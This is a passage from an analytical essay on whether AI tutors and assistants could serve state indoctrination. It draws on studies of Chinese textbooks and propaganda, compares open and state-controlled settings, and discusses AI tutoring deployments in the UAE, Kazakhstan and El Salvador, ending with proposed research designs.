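People under an authoritarian government may repeat a doctrine without believing it, so Cantoni and colleagues looked for signs of this among the Chinese students. The most common rating of trust in local government was 3 out of 5 with both the old and the new textbooks. With the new books, fewer students chose 1, 2 or 3, and the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. If students had just been giving an approved answer, their ratings would probably have clustered around it. Cautious students, who had the most reason to give such an answer, showed no larger effect than others. But the survey avoided taboo subjects such as multi-party elections, where students would have had more reason to hide their views.

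Propaganda can also produce obedience without belief. Haifeng Huang's *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) reports that Chinese students who knew more official propaganda were not more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping order and were less willing to take part in dissent. AI assistants that answered every political question with the official line might have the same effect. Users could find the answers ridiculous and still conclude that a government able to control every assistant was too strong to oppose.

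### How AI compares with the old conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that make indoctrination easier. No study has tested them all together, and the Chinese textbooks had some effect even though students had access to other sources.

| Condition | AI in an open society | AI where the state decides which models people may use |
|---|---|---|
| A captive, often young audience | Adults can switch assistants, but pupils may have to use the one their school provides | Schools can require an approved tutor, and adults have few alternatives |
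| Control of rival sources | Other assistants and news are easy to find, though many people won't compare them | The state can block rivals, and few people may try to get around it |
| Repetition over years | Politics rarely comes up, and companies compete | Schools can repeat a doctrine, and approved assistants can back it up |
| Agreement with existing beliefs | Flattery provides this, but no single doctrine can flatter everyone | Strong where schools and news already teach the doctrine |
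| Rewards or penalties for conformity | Few for ordinary users | Exams, careers and fear of punishment |

AI in an open society meets few of these conditions at once, except perhaps in schools. A state that controls AI can meet all of them, but it usually controls schools and news too, so AI would strengthen an existing system. The filters on Chinese models provide only part of what indoctrination requires, because an assistant that refuses to discuss politics hides rival views without teaching a doctrine.

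The last condition may matter less than the others. Cantoni and colleagues found mostly similar effects among science students, whose politics exam counted for much less in university admissions. Exams may be useful mainly for getting students to study the material at all.

AI could also end governments' reliance on teachers, who can skip a chapter or show by their tone that they don't believe it. An AI tutor would give the approved version in every classroom, and it could record which pupils argued. Amodei has a similar worry about police and soldiers, and both worries depend on the AI obeying.

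### AI in schools

Governments have begun putting AI into schools, although the deployments described here have no documented political purpose. Singer (2026) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to give over 200,000 students and teaching staff in the United Arab Emirates AI software and train them to use it. A Kazakh company arranged for 165,000 educators to get a version of ChatGPT. The Kazakh agreement covers teachers, so it gives whoever controls the AI a less direct route to pupils than an AI tutor would.

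El Salvador's plans go further. In December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that Grok would tutor more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. The company promised to align the lessons with the curriculum, which the government sets. The president, Nayib Bukele, faces few checks on his power, and his party abolished presidential term limits in 2025. xAI has also admitted that someone changed Grok's political instructions without permission, so a slant could also come from someone outside the government.

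Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) reports faster progress under a reform backed by the World Bank, which had brought AI tutors to 1,000 schools by October, up from ten in 2024, and aims to reach about 500,000 students. The system tracks students' learning in real time. The reform began before the xAI agreement, and it is unclear how many of the tutors, if any, use Grok.

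*Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports Bukele's claim that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors have reached the academic level of Germany and Sweden. Even if the claim is right, it concerns academic results, not indoctrination. But pupils would already have some trust in a tutor that had taught them maths well by the time it taught them about the constitution.

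### Could AI answer every doubt?

A textbook gives every pupil the same argument, and a teacher with 35 pupils can't deal with all their private objections, but an AI tutor could. If a girl said that her uncle had gone to prison for a joke about the president, the tutor could produce a sympathetic explanation within seconds and return to the subject whenever she seemed unsure. On this view, historical studies underestimate AI because the old propagandists couldn't respond to each person's doubts in this way.

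The objection has some support. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a chatbot responded to each person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell and stayed lower for at least two months. But that chatbot was arguing for the truth, and people could check its claims. In other experiments, using personal data has added little to persuasion. The tutor also can't answer a doubt that a student never expresses, and a girl whose uncle is in prison has good reason to keep quiet.

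A fair test would compare three groups of pupils over a school year: one with a textbook, one with an AI tutor that presents the same material but doesn't discuss objections, and one with an AI tutor that answers them. To avoid indoctrinating anyone in politics, researchers could teach one side of a harmless historical dispute among experts. A year later, they would show all the pupils strong evidence for the other side and ask for their views both privately and in front of classmates. If answering objections removes the limits that indoctrination had before AI, the third group should be the least willing to reconsider, even in private.

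El Salvador may also offer a natural experiment, because its AI tutors are reaching schools at different times, much as the Chinese textbooks reached provinces. Researchers could survey successive year groups about their trust in the government and see whether it jumps when the tutors arrive. They would need to separate the effect of any political slant from gratitude for better lessons, perhaps by checking whether pupils' views change most on the subjects where the tutor's answers are one-sided.
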